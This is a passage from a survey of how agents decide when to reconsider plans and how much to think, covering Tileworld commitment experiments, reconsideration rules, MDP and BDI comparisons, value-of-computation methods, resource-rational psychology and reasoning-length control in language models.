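Cariani describes how their agent chose a hole. In the more sophisticated of two versions, it estimated each hole's likely value by dividing the score by the travelling involved:

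LV(hole) = score / (distance from agent to hole + 2 × total distance from hole to the tiles needed)

The override was simpler and compared only the scores. It reopened the plan when:

score of new hole − score of current hole > v

The threshold v sets how bold the agent is. The agent ignores every new hole when v is very high and considers every new hole when v is minus infinity.

Suppose v is 10 and the agent is heading to the first of these holes when the other two appear. Each hole needs two tiles.

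| Hole | Score | Distance from agent | Distances to tiles | Likely value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current target | 60 | 6 | 3 and 4 | 60/20 = 3 |
| New hole A | 80 | 12 | 6 and 8 | 80/40 = 2 |
| New hole B | 50 | 2 | 1 and 3 | 50/10 = 5 |

The rule makes two kinds of mistake here. Hole A triggers the override because it is worth 20 points more, but the deliberation is wasted because the agent keeps its current target. Hole B is the best of the three, but the agent never considers it because its score is too low.

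Computing a likely value takes only a few additions and a division, so a filter saves little computation here. Pollack and Ringuette acknowledged that a separate filter may be redundant when deliberation is very simple. Pollack later added fuel, tiles of different shapes and several kinds of goal, partly to give the agent more to deliberate about.

### Bold and cautious agents in changing worlds

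David Kinny and Michael Georgeff simplified the Tileworld for *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). Their agent only had to reach a hole to score, and it always knew where the holes were. They varied the planning time and the rate at which the world changed, ran five games for each data point, and measured the agent's score as a share of the maximum possible.

The agents ranged from the boldest, which made a new plan only after finishing the old one, to the most cautious, which made a new plan after every step. If each step takes one unit of time and planning takes two, the boldest agent reaches a hole ten steps away in 12 units. The most cautious agent plans before every step and takes 30, by which time the hole may have disappeared.

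In Kinny and Georgeff's experiments, bold agents did better than cautious ones when planning took a long time. When planning was quick, the cautious agents matched them in fast-changing worlds, where a bold agent often kept heading for a hole that no longer existed. Kinny and Georgeff then tested a bold agent that also made a new plan whenever its target disappeared, and it did better than the more cautious agents throughout.

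The cautious agents' advantage in fast worlds seems to have come mostly from noticing that a target had disappeared, which an agent can do without reconsidering everything else. The original bold agent was closer to blind commitment, while the improved agent resembles Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent, which gives up an intention it no longer believes it can achieve.

According to Cariani, the experiments show that bold agents do better in slow worlds and cautious agents do best in very fast ones. This summary leaves out how long planning takes, and its claim about very fast worlds fails when the comparison includes a bold agent that notices when its target has vanished.

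A larger experiment from 1994, reported in Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, also supports commitment. It used the extended Tileworld to test 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination (7,854 in all). The most committed agent outscored the least committed one at every rate of change, but the differences at the slowest and fastest rates were not statistically significant.

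The advantage was largest when the world changed at an intermediate rate. In a slow world, few new options turn up and the agent usually has time to consider them. As the world speeds up, ignoring options saves more time, but each missed opportunity also matters more because the agent completes fewer tasks. Beyond a certain point, making an agent more committed no longer improved its score.

These results come from one family of simulated worlds, where the main harm from ignoring a new option is losing a few points. They would not justify boldness in a robot that might ignore a person stepping into its path.

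### Rules for reconsidering

An agent can replan at fixed intervals, regardless of what has changed since its last plan, or it can follow a rule that takes those changes into account. Suppose an agent in the simplified Tileworld is eight steps from a hole worth 60 points. Since it last deliberated, two holes have appeared, one of them two steps away and worth 50.

| Rule | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
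| Fixed interval | Have five steps passed since the last plan? | Depends only on the clock |
| Score threshold | Is a new hole worth at least 11 points more? | Carries on |
| Estimated benefit | Is the target at least as far away as the average square divided by the number of new holes? | Reconsiders, if the average distance is 10, because 8 is more than 5 |
| Cheap features | Is a new hole much better in score or much closer? | Reconsiders, if six steps closer counts as much closer |

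Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, proposed the rule based on estimated benefit. They derived it from the theory of metareasoning, which concerns deciding which computations to run and when to stop. Their agent carries on when:

distance to target < average distance to a square / estimated number of new holes

The agent has more reason to continue with its plan when its target is near, and more reason to deliberate when many new holes have appeared. It estimates the number of new holes from how often holes appear, so it does not have to look at them.

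Schut and Wooldridge tested their rule for reconsidering plans on a 20 by 20 grid, with 25 trials of 15,000 time steps for each setting. When planning took no time, the agent using the rule beat both a bold and a cautious agent at every rate of change. When planning took a long time, it scored about as well as the bold agent but moved fewer steps. This is good evidence that an agent can do better by adjusting its own boldness. However, the agent was given the distribution of new holes, which it would have to learn in an unfamiliar environment.

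Cariani objects that the rule depends on two rather arbitrary quantities. It doesn't account for how many points a hole is worth, and it makes the agent more likely to carry on near the edge of the grid, where the average square is farther away. Every hole in the experiment was worth ten points, so the first objection matters less there than it does for anyone who wants to use the rule elsewhere.

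Comparing the overall desirability of the options would solve this problem, but that is roughly what deliberation does, so it would save little. Cariani proposes that the agent compare only those features that it already knows or can check almost for free. If dᵢ is one such feature, a new option triggers the override when, for at least one i:

dᵢ(new option) − dᵢ(current plan) > τᵢ

Each feature has its own threshold τᵢ. Someone who has planned a trip to New York to see a musical might reconsider if a favourite singer announces a concert at home, without first working out the cost of cancelling the hotel. Cariani also restricts the comparison to options that answer the same question. For example, an agent compares a new hole with its current target, but not with a decision about when to refuel.

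Pollack and Ringuette's rule is a special case in which score is the only feature. If the rule had also used distance, the agent would have noticed hole B in the earlier example.

Cariani has not tested the proposal in simulations, and it could fail in two ways. An option that is slightly better in every respect would never trigger the override, even if those small advantages added up to a large one. Adding features also makes false alarms more likely. If each option has ten independent features, and each feature has a 10% chance of exceeding its threshold, about 65% of options will trigger the override. The designer would have to raise the thresholds as features were added, which would make the first problem worse.

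### Judging habits by their consequences

All these rules use a fixed test to determine whether the agent reconsiders, so the agent doesn't have to deliberate about whether to deliberate. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman argues that people mostly do the same. Suppose a woman has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert, and finds that the tickets cost more than she expected. She can still afford them, so she doesn't have to reconsider, but the price gives her some reason to. Whether she does usually depends on habit.

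Bratman judges her habit by how well it serves her in the long run, as he does with the man driving to work in the snow. So it can be reasonable for her to go to the theatre even if she would have changed her mind had she thought about it. Sticking to plans saves her time. It also makes friends more willing to make plans with her, because she reliably turns up, and makes her more willing to start a long project, because she can expect to finish it.

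Bratman makes an exception for obvious mistakes, in response to the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's objection to following useful moral rules even when breaking them would clearly be better. If it is obvious to the woman that reconsidering would be worth it, and she has no special reason to distrust her judgement, she has to reconsider.

He suggests that a designer of artificial agents may not need this exception, because they only have to ask which habits work best overall. A puzzle by Gregory Kavka shows how the two standards can differ. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you ill for a while. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon you have no reason to drink. In the version Bratman discusses, a machine also checks whether you can carry out the intention. If you know you will reconsider,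 you fail the test.

An agent that never reconsidered this kind of intention would drink the toxin and be a million dollars richer. Bratman thinks a reflective person should not drink, but that a designer might reasonably build an agent that would. This distinction would be harder to maintain if the agent could examine its own habits and ask what justified them.

### How far from optimal?

The Tileworld experiments up to this point compare ways of reconsidering only with each other, so they do not show how far the best one falls short of an optimal policy. In *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, Simari and Parsons tried to measure this gap by treating the simplified Tileworld as an MDP.

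On an n by n grid, the agent can be on any of n² squares, and each square either has a hole or does not. The number of states is therefore:

n² × 2^(n²)

The number of states is 4,608 for a 3 by 3 grid and 1,048,576 for a 4 by 4 grid, which was about the limit for an exact solution when Simari and Parsons did this work in 2004. A computer with more resources might have managed a 5 by 5 grid, which has 839 million states. Faster computers raise the limit only slightly, because a 6 by 6 grid has nearly 3,000 times as many states as a 5 by 5 grid. A 20 by 20 grid has about 10^123 states.

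Simari and Parsons therefore had to approximate the optimal policy. One type of MDP agent considered only the nearest one, two or three holes. Another combined the exact solutions for four overlapping 4 by 4 grids into a 7 by 7 window centred on the agent, then took the action from the most promising of the four solutions.

They compared these agents with a BDI agent that used Schut and Wooldridge's adaptive approach, running each model 20 times at each rate of change. On a 7 by 7 grid, the best MDP agent outperformed the BDI agent even when the BDI agent could plan instantly. On a 20 by 20 grid, the BDI agent did far better when the world changed slowly and never did worse, although it had to spend time planning.

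The second result is weak evidence about MDPs in general. On the large grid, the agent with the window could see only three squares in each direction, or at most 49 of the 400 squares, while the BDI agent could see them all. The MDP agents did worse when they were also told how many other holes were near each hole. Simari and Parsons call their approximations somewhat crude and the work preliminary. A fairer test today would include an agent that learned a policy from features of the whole grid, without listing every state.

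The MDP agent does its calculations beforehand and can act immediately, but only in a world small enough to solve or simplify. The BDI agent plans for one hole at a time, so it can handle a much larger map but may miss a better route through several holes.

### Turning plans into policies and back

The two approaches are closer than treating them as competitors suggests. *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture* (Simari and Parsons, 2006) showed how to convert between plans and policies.

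One can get a plan from a policy by following its recommended actions from the agent's current state, assuming that each has its most likely result. The state where the values stop rising becomes the intention, and the actions leading to it become the plan.

A designer can turn a plan into a policy by assigning increasing rewards, such as 1, 2 and 3, to the states along the plan's path. A standard MDP algorithm then computes values for the other states, so the agent also has an action to take if it strays from the path. If the algorithm stops early, the agent may take the shortest way back to the path even when a new route to the goal would be better.

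Simari and Parsons conclude that a BDI agent's plans will match an optimal policy if the agent always selects the best intention, the best plan for it and the best times to reconsider. The last condition matters when actions have uncertain results. Suppose a robot can do an easy job worth 6, or go to a junction where it will see which of two doors is open. Each door is equally likely to be the open one, and a job worth 10 lies behind each. If the robot must commit to a door in advance, going to the junction is worth 5 on average. If it can revise its plan when it gets there, the junction is worth 10. A robot that compared fixed plans would take the easy job, but under the optimal policy it would go to the junction.

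The other conditions are just as demanding. To select the best intention, an agent would need to know the resources each one would require and its chance of success, but a BDI agent usually makes its detailed plan only after choosing an intention. Simari and Parsons also say that converting all of a BDI agent's possible plans into one policy would take at least as much computation as solving the MDP directly. The result shows that BDI agents are not inherently suboptimal, but it doesn't give designers a way to make them optimal with little computation.

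### When language-model agents replan

In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) studied Kinny and Georgeff's question in agents built on language models. They had Llama-3.3-70B write a new plan at every step, at longer fixed intervals, or never. They tested it from 100 random starting points in each of two environments, a search through a partly hidden network and Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. In both, planning at an intermediate frequency worked better than planning at every step or never planning.

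Neither environment changes while the agent thinks, so outdated plans cannot explain why always planning failed. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that new plans make the agent's behaviour unstable, for example when it abandons a subgoal halfway and retraces its steps. This problem did not arise in the Tileworld, where the agents always made correct plans.

The researchers also trained a smaller model to choose when to plan. They first showed it examples with plans at varying intervals, then rewarded it for success in Crafter. The model learned to keep its plan and replace it when necessary, and it reached complex goals more consistently than a similarly trained model that never planned.

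*PilotRL* (2025) found the opposite pattern with a model trained to follow plans. On the simulated navigation tasks in BabyAI, updating the plan at every step worked best, and updating it only every five steps cut the success rate by 14.96%. Agents also took longer when they updated less often, averaging 18.2 steps with an update every two steps and 24.5 with one every five. But the training method updated the plan at every step, so the other schedules may have been at a disadvantage. The best frequency probably depends on the task and the quality of the new plans, and neither experiment supports one frequency for all agents.

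Replanning in response to particular events can avoid the choice of a frequency. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) tested an agent that works with a partner and interrupts its current activity when the partner's behaviour contradicts what it believed. In one setting, it did about as well as agents that replanned far more often:

| When the agent replans | Replans per episode | Average reward |
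|---|---|---|
| A contradiction appears | 2 | 1,533 |
| Every ten steps | 43 | 1,490 |
| The partner finishes an activity or is holding a relevant item | 169 | 1,510 |
| A separate language model recommends it | 119 | 1,480 |

This agent resembles the bold agent that replans when its target vanishes, since both react to evidence against something their plan depends on. The rewards are too similar to show that replanning less often improved the agent's work, but it greatly reduced computation.

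Other designs use a threshold. The agent in *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025) measures how much the situation has changed since it made its plan, and replans when the change is large enough. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) adds a controller that decides both whether to replan and how much text the model may process. In long tasks, the record of observations and messages keeps growing, so each new plan takes longer than the last, and frequent replanning may become impractical as the task goes on.

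An agent that changes its plan has not necessarily given up too early. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) compared agents' plans for using websites with plans written by people. After the agents had explored the site and replanned, the share of perfectly matching steps in their ordinary-language plans fell from 60.6% to 56.1%, but the agents completed significantly more of their subgoals. The new plans were easier to carry out, presumably because the agents had learned what the sites allowed.

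Agents also have trouble when they are forced to change plans. In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) gave agents tasks to solve by combining functions from a set of more than 4,000. Some functions then stopped working, but there was always another way to finish the task. The agents struggled to find backup plans and to carry them out. An agent could fail in this way because it keeps trying the broken function, gives up on a solvable task, or switches to a plan that is no better. A stricter rule for dropping plans would help only in the first case.

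### Repair, replace or give up

Once a plan has broken, the agent can also repair part of it and keep the rest. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, models the choice by comparing three values:

- Repair: V − Δ(d) − cost of repair − σ × steps changed by the repair
- Replan: V − cost of replanning − σ × steps changed by the new plan
- Abandon: W

V is the value of completing the best new plan, and W is the value of giving up or asking a person for help. The damage d is the share of the remaining plan that the agent has to recheck, and Δ(d) is the quality it loses by repairing the plan. σ is the burden that each changed step puts on other people or agents who were relying on the plan.

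If a new plan is better than giving up, the agent should repair minor damage and replan after major damage. In Tewari's numerical example, the plan has 30 steps left and making a new plan has a cost of 3. If changing a step has no cost to anyone, the agent should replan once the damage exceeds about 32% of the plan. If each changed step has a cost of 0.25, the threshold rises to about 65%.

When a step fails, how much of the plan an agent must recheck depends on how the steps are connected. If a 30-step plan is a single chain, with each step depending on the one before it, a failure at a random step forces the agent to recheck 15.5 steps on average, including the one that failed. With three separate chains of ten steps, the average is 5.5. An agent can therefore make its plans easier to keep by making their parts less dependent on each other.

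Tewari's numerical tests check the mathematics, not the behaviour of real agents, but a travel-planning benchmark by Yuan and colleagues gives the model some support. According to Tewari, methods that repaired an itinerary kept 86–92% of it, while full replanning kept 57–65%. No strategy was best in every case, but one repair method succeeded at least as often as full replanning except when several disruptions occurred together and the strongest model did the replanning.

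The model also implies that an agent should replan after every disturbance if making a new plan takes no time or computation and nobody else relies on the old one. The exception is when the agent can repair minor damage to the old plan just as easily and without loss of quality. When planning is this easy, saving thought is no longer a reason to commit to a plan, which leaves only the benefits of coordination that Bratman describes.

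Paglieri and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt this prediction for current agents. Their agents worked alone in environments that did not change while they planned, and still did worse when they planned at every step. Tewari's basic model assumes that replanning produces the best plan available, but a language model may replace a plan with a worse one. An extension of Tewari's model allows for planning that sometimes fails. An agent with an unreliable planner can sensibly keep a plan that works, even when making a new one would take no time or resources.

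## Weighing further thought against its cost

Besides making a new plan, an agent can use its time to look further ahead, run another simulation or recheck an estimate. Metareasoning covers all of these choices. Expected utility is still the standard, but each computation is treated as an act, with benefits to weigh against the time and other resources it uses.

### Type II rationality

Good's type II rationality takes into account the time and effort that thinking takes. Russell and Subramanian interpret this to mean that an agent compares different courses of thinking together with the act each leads to. In a chess game with a limit of one minute per move, the agent would examine whichever positions led it to the best move it could find within the minute.

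A chess program with a minute to move can't simply work out which positions are best to examine, because that may itself take longer than a minute. Good proposed a fairly simple way to control a chess program's search, which Russell and Subramanian describe as nearly practical but far from optimal.

### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald expressed the benefit of thinking as a quantity a program can estimate. The value of computation (VOC) is the expected improvement in the agent's choice if it runs a computation and then continues to think optimally, minus the utility lost by doing all that thinking. The agent should run the computation with the highest VOC, and act when none has a positive VOC.

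If the agent will run only one more computation, c, the formula is:

VOC(c) = E[value of the best-looking act after c] − value of the best-looking act now − cost of c

Suppose option A is worth 10 and option B is equally likely to be worth 4 or 14. B is worth 9 on average, so an agent that stops now takes A and gets 10. If it first works out B's value, it takes B if that value is 14 and A if it is 4, for an expected result of (14 + 10)/2 = 12. The computation raises the expected result by 2, so it is worth doing if the time and resources it uses are worth less than 2.

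Further thought helps here only because it might change the agent's choice. If B could be worth only 4 or 9, the agent would take A whatever it learned, so even a very small computation would be wasted.

### Algorithms that can stop at any time

An agent that may stop thinking at any moment needs an answer ready when it does. An anytime algorithm provides one, and the answer generally improves the longer the algorithm runs. For example, a chess program can search one move ahead, then two, then three, and play the best move from the last search it completed.

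Horvitz applies this to a medical system that has to decide on a treatment while a patient is struggling to breathe. The system can estimate the probability of a disease by running many random simulations, or it can use a simplified model that gives a rough answer sooner. The value of either answer falls as the patient waits. In this made-up example, waiting costs 5% of the remaining value per minute for a stable patient and 30% for an urgent one:

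| Minutes | Simulation's answer | Simplified model's answer | Share of value left, stable patient | Share of value left, urgent patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50 | 95% | 70% |
| 2 | 55 | 60 | 90% | 49% |
| 4 | 80 | 65 | 81% | 24% |
| 8 | 95 | 66 | 66% | 6% |

For the stable patient, the best choice in the table is to run the simulation for four minutes, which is worth 80 × 0.81 ≈ 65. Running it for eight minutes would give a more accurate answer but a worse result for the patient. For the urgent patient, the best choice is the simplified model after one minute, worth 50 × 0.70 = 35. If the system also had a default treatment worth 40 immediately, it should give that to the urgent patient without calculating anything.

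The system needs an advance estimate of how quickly each method's answers improve with more computing time. Researchers call this a performance profile and usually estimate it from the method's results on earlier problems. A profile based on typical patients may be misleading for an unusual patient.

### The trouble with looking one step ahead

To calculate the full value of computation (VOC), an agent has to predict what it will compute later. The simplest approximation is to treat the next computation as the last one. This one-step rule gives the right answer when every further computation helps less than the one before, but otherwise it can make the agent stop too early.

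Suppose A is still worth 10, and B is now worth 8 plus two independent parts, each equally likely to be +1.5 or −1.5. Checking a part lowers the agent's payoff by 0.05. After one check, the agent expects B to be worth either 9.5 or 6.5. Both are less than 10, so one check never changes the agent's choice. Under the one-step rule, the check is therefore worth −0.05, so the agent takes A without checking either part.

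A better policy is to check the first part, and check the second only if the first is favourable. One time in four, both parts are favourable and B is worth 11, which is 1 more than A, so the expected gain before costs is 0.25. The agent always makes the first check and makes the second half the time, so the expected cost is 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.075. The net gain is 0.175, compared with 0.15 for always checking both parts.

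Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) prove in *Selecting Computations* that an agent using the one-step rule never continues computing when the optimal policy would stop, though it may stop too early.

The problem is common in practice. Conitzer and Sandholm point out in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that many algorithms have a setup phase during which their answers don't improve. An agent that looked only at the next second of running time would never start one.

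### Why agents can't plan their thinking perfectly

One remedy is to evaluate whole sequences of computations, which Hay and colleagues do by treating deliberation as a Markov decision process. Each state is what the agent has learned so far, and the available actions are to run another computation or to stop. Each computation carries a negative reward. When the agent stops, it receives the expected utility of the act that looks best.

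Under an optimal policy for this MDP, the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information about the options divided by the cost of a computation. In the two-part example, perfect information is worth 0.25 and a check costs 0.05, so the upper bound is five checks, and the optimal policy runs 1.5 on average.

In a particular case, though, an agent following the optimal policy may incur a higher cost from thinking than it expected to gain. In one of Hay and colleagues' examples, the agent chooses between a sure reward of 0.5 and a gamble that pays 1 with a probability of either 1/3 or 2/3. It doesn't know which, but it can simulate the gamble at a cost of 0.005 per simulation. Its best policy is to continue until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. This takes 3.6 simulations on average, at a cost of 0.018, and raises the expected reward by 0.05. If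 the agent happens to need more than ten simulations, their cost exceeds that gain.

About 2% of the time, the agent needs more than ten simulations and spends more than 0.05. It is still right to continue, because when successes and failures are level, the results so far have cancelled out and the agent is in the same position as when it started, apart from what it has already spent and can't recover.

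Finding the optimal policy is easy in an example this small but much harder in larger problems, especially if the world changes while the agent thinks. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) studies agents such as a drone that uses power to hold its position while it plans. To decide when to plan, the drone has to consider every combination of a situation in the world and a stage in its planning program. With 1,000 situations and a million stages, that is a billion combinations.

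Lin proves that solving this larger problem is at most polynomially harder than running the original planning program to completion. But the method in the proof first runs that program to completion, so the agent does all the planning before deciding whether to do it. The proof also assumes that the agent knows how its planning program will progress. And since metareasoning takes time too, the agent would have to decide how much of it to do, which brings back the regress.

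The problem remains hard even when the agent knows exactly how useful each hour of thinking will be. Conitzer and Sandholm describe a newspaper company with delivery trucks in three cities. The company can save money by running an algorithm that improves each city's routes, and it knows how much it will save for any running time. With five hours available, it can save at most 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it should instead spend all six on the third city, which saves 4.

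Conitzer and Sandholm prove that dividing time optimally among many such problems is NP-complete, but that the optimal division can be found in polynomial time if extra time always brings diminishing returns. They also show that when an agent can investigate several options before choosing one, deciding which to investigate first is NP-hard, even if each investigation takes a single step.

These results support Conlisk's point that deciding how much to think is often harder than the original problem. Approximate metareasoning may still be worthwhile if it saves more computation than it uses.

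### Approximations

Hay and colleagues studied a "blinkered" policy that improves on the one-step rule by planning several computations ahead. It considers only one option at a time, comparing it with the best alternative as if the agent could learn nothing more about the others. This would solve the two-part example, because both checks concern B. The policy is harder to use in planning, where a single computation may affect the value of many plans.

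Another approach is to learn from experience which computations are useful. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) uses the fact that the benefit of further thought is at least the benefit of one more computation and at most the benefit of perfect information. Both bounds are easier to estimate than the benefit itself. The program estimates the value of computation (VOC) as a weighted average of these benefits minus a multiple of the cost, and learns the weights through practice.

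In the two-part example, one check has a benefit of 0 and perfect information has a benefit of 0.25. Weighting these equally gives an estimated VOC of 0.125 − 0.05 = 0.075, so the agent makes the first check. If the result is bad, B can no longer beat A, both benefits are 0, and the agent stops. If the result is good, the second check has a benefit of 0.5, so the agent makes it. The initial estimate is too low, but the agent makes the right choice at every step.

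Callaway and colleagues tested the method on a task in which an agent predicts one of two outcomes, such as whether a stock will rise or fall. The agent earns 1 for a correct prediction and loses 1 for a wrong one. Before predicting, it can buy up to 29 pieces of evidence. The one-step rule does badly because it stops after the first piece. A second piece on its own has no expected benefit, since it could at most cancel the first and leave the agent undecided.

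The learned method scored at most 5.19% less than the optimal policy, and on average 20.3% more than the one-step rule. It learned its weights over 500 rounds of 2,500 practice problems. This much practice makes sense only for an agent that will face many similar decisions.

Even the one-step rule can improve on searching without regard to value. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Russell and Wefald used the rule to choose which positions to examine in the board game Othello. Although they acknowledged that its assumption is untenable in general, their program soundly beat one that used alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips moves it can prove irrelevant. Both programs used the same method to evaluate positions, but theirs examined significantly fewer.

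Hay and colleagues found a similar advantage in Go, where their rules based on the value of computation did better than the methods many programs used at the time. Those programs simulated games to estimate how good each move was, and they chose which move to simulate with methods designed to maximize a gambler's winnings from several slot machines. A gambler loses money by playing a bad machine, but simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. The slot-machine methods therefore avoid unpromising moves too much, and they include no rule for when to stop.

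These results show that a rough estimate of the VOC can be useful. But nobody could calculate the optimal policy for a whole game of Othello or Go, so we don't know how close the programs came to the best use of their time.

### Charging for departures from a default

These methods all need a list of the computations that the agent could run. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, propose a model that doesn't. It assumes that an agent has a default policy, which gives the probability P₀(x) that it would choose each option x without thinking. Thinking changes these probabilities to P(x), and the cost depends on how much they change. The agent chooses P to maximise:

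Σ P(x) U(x) − α Σ P(x) log(P(x) / P₀(x))

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is zero if the agent keeps to its default. The number α is the price of departing from it. The best probabilities are:

P(x) = P₀(x) e^(U(x)/α) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. As α approaches 0, thinking becomes free and the agent always takes the best option, as expected utility theory recommends. As α grows without limit, the agent keeps to its default.

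Suppose a commuter takes her usual route 90% of the time by default. That route has a utility of 10, and a new route has a utility of 12. If α is 1, she should take the new route 45% of the time. Her expected utility minus the cost is then 10.49, compared with 10.20 if she keeps to her default and 9.70 if she always takes the new route. She does better by mixing the two routes because becoming certain of the new one would add more cost than utility. In standard decision theory, by contrast, an agent never needs to choose at random.

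Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe a way to make such choices without comparing every option. The agent draws an option at random from its default policy and accepts it with a probability that rises with its utility. If it rejects the option, it draws again. This is like satisficing with an aspiration level that varies at random. If the acceptance probability is e^((U(x) − U*)/α), where U* is the highest possible utility, and the agent may draw the same option again, the procedure produces exactly the probabilities in the formula:

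| α | Probability of the new route | Average number of draws |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.997 | 10 |

A lower α leads to better choices but a longer search. Ortega and colleagues ran the procedure on a million options and found that each increase in search effort improved the result by less than the previous one. The length of the search doesn't depend on the number of options, as long as the proportion of good ones stays the same, which is an advantage over exhaustive search.

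However, the model leaves out how hard it is to evaluate a single option. In Lipman's example, an agent chooses between $100 and a prize that depends on whether a certain number is prime. If the default and the utilities are the same, choosing correctly takes the same effort in the model whether the number has three digits or 500. Ortega and colleagues' procedure also assumes that the agent can evaluate any option in a fixed number of steps. The model therefore suits an agent with very many options that are each easy to judge, but the designer of an agent with two options that are hard to judge still needs to consider particular computations.

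### Resource-rational people

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths use the same trade-off to explain how people think. In a resource-rational analysis, a researcher describes the problem a person has to solve, the mental procedures available, and the time and effort each one takes. The researcher then works out which procedure best balances results against time and effort, and compares it with what people do. If the two don't match, the researcher revises the assumptions.

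Icard's *Resource Rationality* (2023) discusses Lieder and colleagues' explanation of anchoring, the tendency for irrelevant numbers to influence people's estimates. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people saw a roulette wheel stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Those who saw a higher number gave higher estimates.

Lieder and colleagues suggest that people who see an irrelevant number before making an estimate start from that number and adjust it repeatedly towards more plausible values. Each adjustment takes effort, so they stop before removing all the bias. Suppose an estimate starts 40 points too low and each adjustment halves the error. The first four adjustments reduce it by 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 points. If the effort of one adjustment is as bad as an error of 4 points, a person should make three adjustments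 and accept an error of 5. If time pressure doubles the burden of each adjustment, the person should stop after two, leaving an error of 10.

This explains why time pressure and distraction affect anchoring, and suggests that the bias may be a side effect of a sensible way of saving effort. The bias can still do harm. Icard notes that random numbers have influenced judges' sentencing decisions, where accuracy matters far more than saving a few seconds of thought.

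A 2013 reading experiment by Lewis and colleagues, which Icard also describes, tested a resource-rational model in more detail. People looked at six four-letter strings and reported whether all six were words. The researchers paid them for speed and penalised mistakes, and varied the balance between the two across three conditions. In the model, a reader must decide how much evidence to gather before looking at the next string, and how much to gather before answering.

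Lewis and colleagues calculated the best thresholds for each condition, using known delays in the eyes and brain. People's behaviour was close to the model's, and they adjusted the time they spent on each word to suit the payments. Versions of the model without these delays matched people's behaviour less well.

### Can the right costs justify anything?

Icard says the most serious risk for this approach is triviality, because any behaviour is optimal under some set of assumptions. If a shopper buys the first laptop she sees, a researcher can say that looking at a second would have taken too much effort, and if she looks at 50, that she finds looking easy. The analysis doesn't explain her behaviour if the researcher decides afterwards how much effort looking takes her, to fit what she did.

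Researchers can answer this objection by measuring the costs separately, or at least by requiring the same costs to explain behaviour in several situations. Lewis and colleagues, for example, took their delays from earlier research. Requiring the same costs across situations can also count against a model, as it did in Caplin and colleagues' experiment on choosing among sums. An optimal model could explain when the students stopped searching only if examining a sum took more effort in short lists than in long ones, although the sums were equally difficult. Choosing the costs freely for each list would have hidden this problem.

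Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tried to avoid assuming the costs of thinking. They analysed more than 12 million online games in which players lose if their clocks run out. They estimated the benefit of thinking about a position by comparing the moves a chess program chose after a shallow search and after a deep one. They also measured how much having less time on the clock hurt a player's prospects.

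Players spent longer on positions where the program gained more from a deep search, and this tendency was greater among stronger players. A simple model using the measured value of time reproduced the general pattern. This is good evidence that people think longer when thinking helps more, but not that they use their time optimally. The positions that are difficult for the program may also differ from those that are difficult for people.

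Some defenders of resource-rational analysis reply to the computational difficulty of metareasoning by saying that evolution has already found efficient procedures, so people don't have to find them. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* presents a proof that finding such procedures is also intractable for evolution. Evolution may still have found good procedures in many cases, but researchers can't assume that it found the best ones.

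The triviality objection matters less for artificial agents, because their designers want to know what an agent should do and can often measure what a second of computation or delay costs. Designers can still reach the wrong answer if they leave out a cost, such as the time a user spends waiting.

### How long should a language model reason?

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Every token takes time and money, so developers also have to decide when the model should stop. One simple method is to have a separate program control the length of the reasoning. In 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues tested this in *s1* with a model based on Qwen2.5-32B. When the model tried to end its reasoning, their program added the word "Wait" and made it continue. The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 50% to 57%.

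The exam has 30 questions, so the improvement is two more correct answers, which is weak evidence on its own. Making the model continue again and again eventually stopped helping and could lead it to repeat itself.

Cutting reasoning short can be worse than skipping it. Ma and colleagues compared the two in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), using a version of DeepSeek-R1. With a limit of about 700 tokens on problems from a 2023 mathematics competition, the model scored 51.3% when it went straight to writing a solution and 28.9% when it reasoned first. A chain of reasoning is therefore not automatically a good anytime algorithm, because a model that has to stop halfway may not have a usable answer yet.

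Training can teach a model to adjust how much it reasons. In *L1* (2025), Aggarwal and Welleck trained models to keep to a length given in the prompt, so that a user can trade accuracy against computation. In *AdaptThink* (2025), Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to decide whether a problem needs a chain of reasoning. On three sets of mathematics problems, the training shortened the model's answers by 53% on average and raised its accuracy by 2.4%.

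AdaptThink trains a model to skip reasoning on problems where reasoning is unlikely to help, which resembles estimating the value of computation (VOC). But a model trained on mathematics problems may misjudge when to reason on other tasks, particularly if it can't identify the difficult ones.

Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) describes tasks where this happens. One task adds irrelevant details to a very easy question, such as how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange. The longer Claude models reasoned, the more these details distracted them. In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their habits. With longer reasoning, some models relied less on sensible evidence, such as hours of study, and more on misleading patterns. Giving them worked examples largely corrected this.

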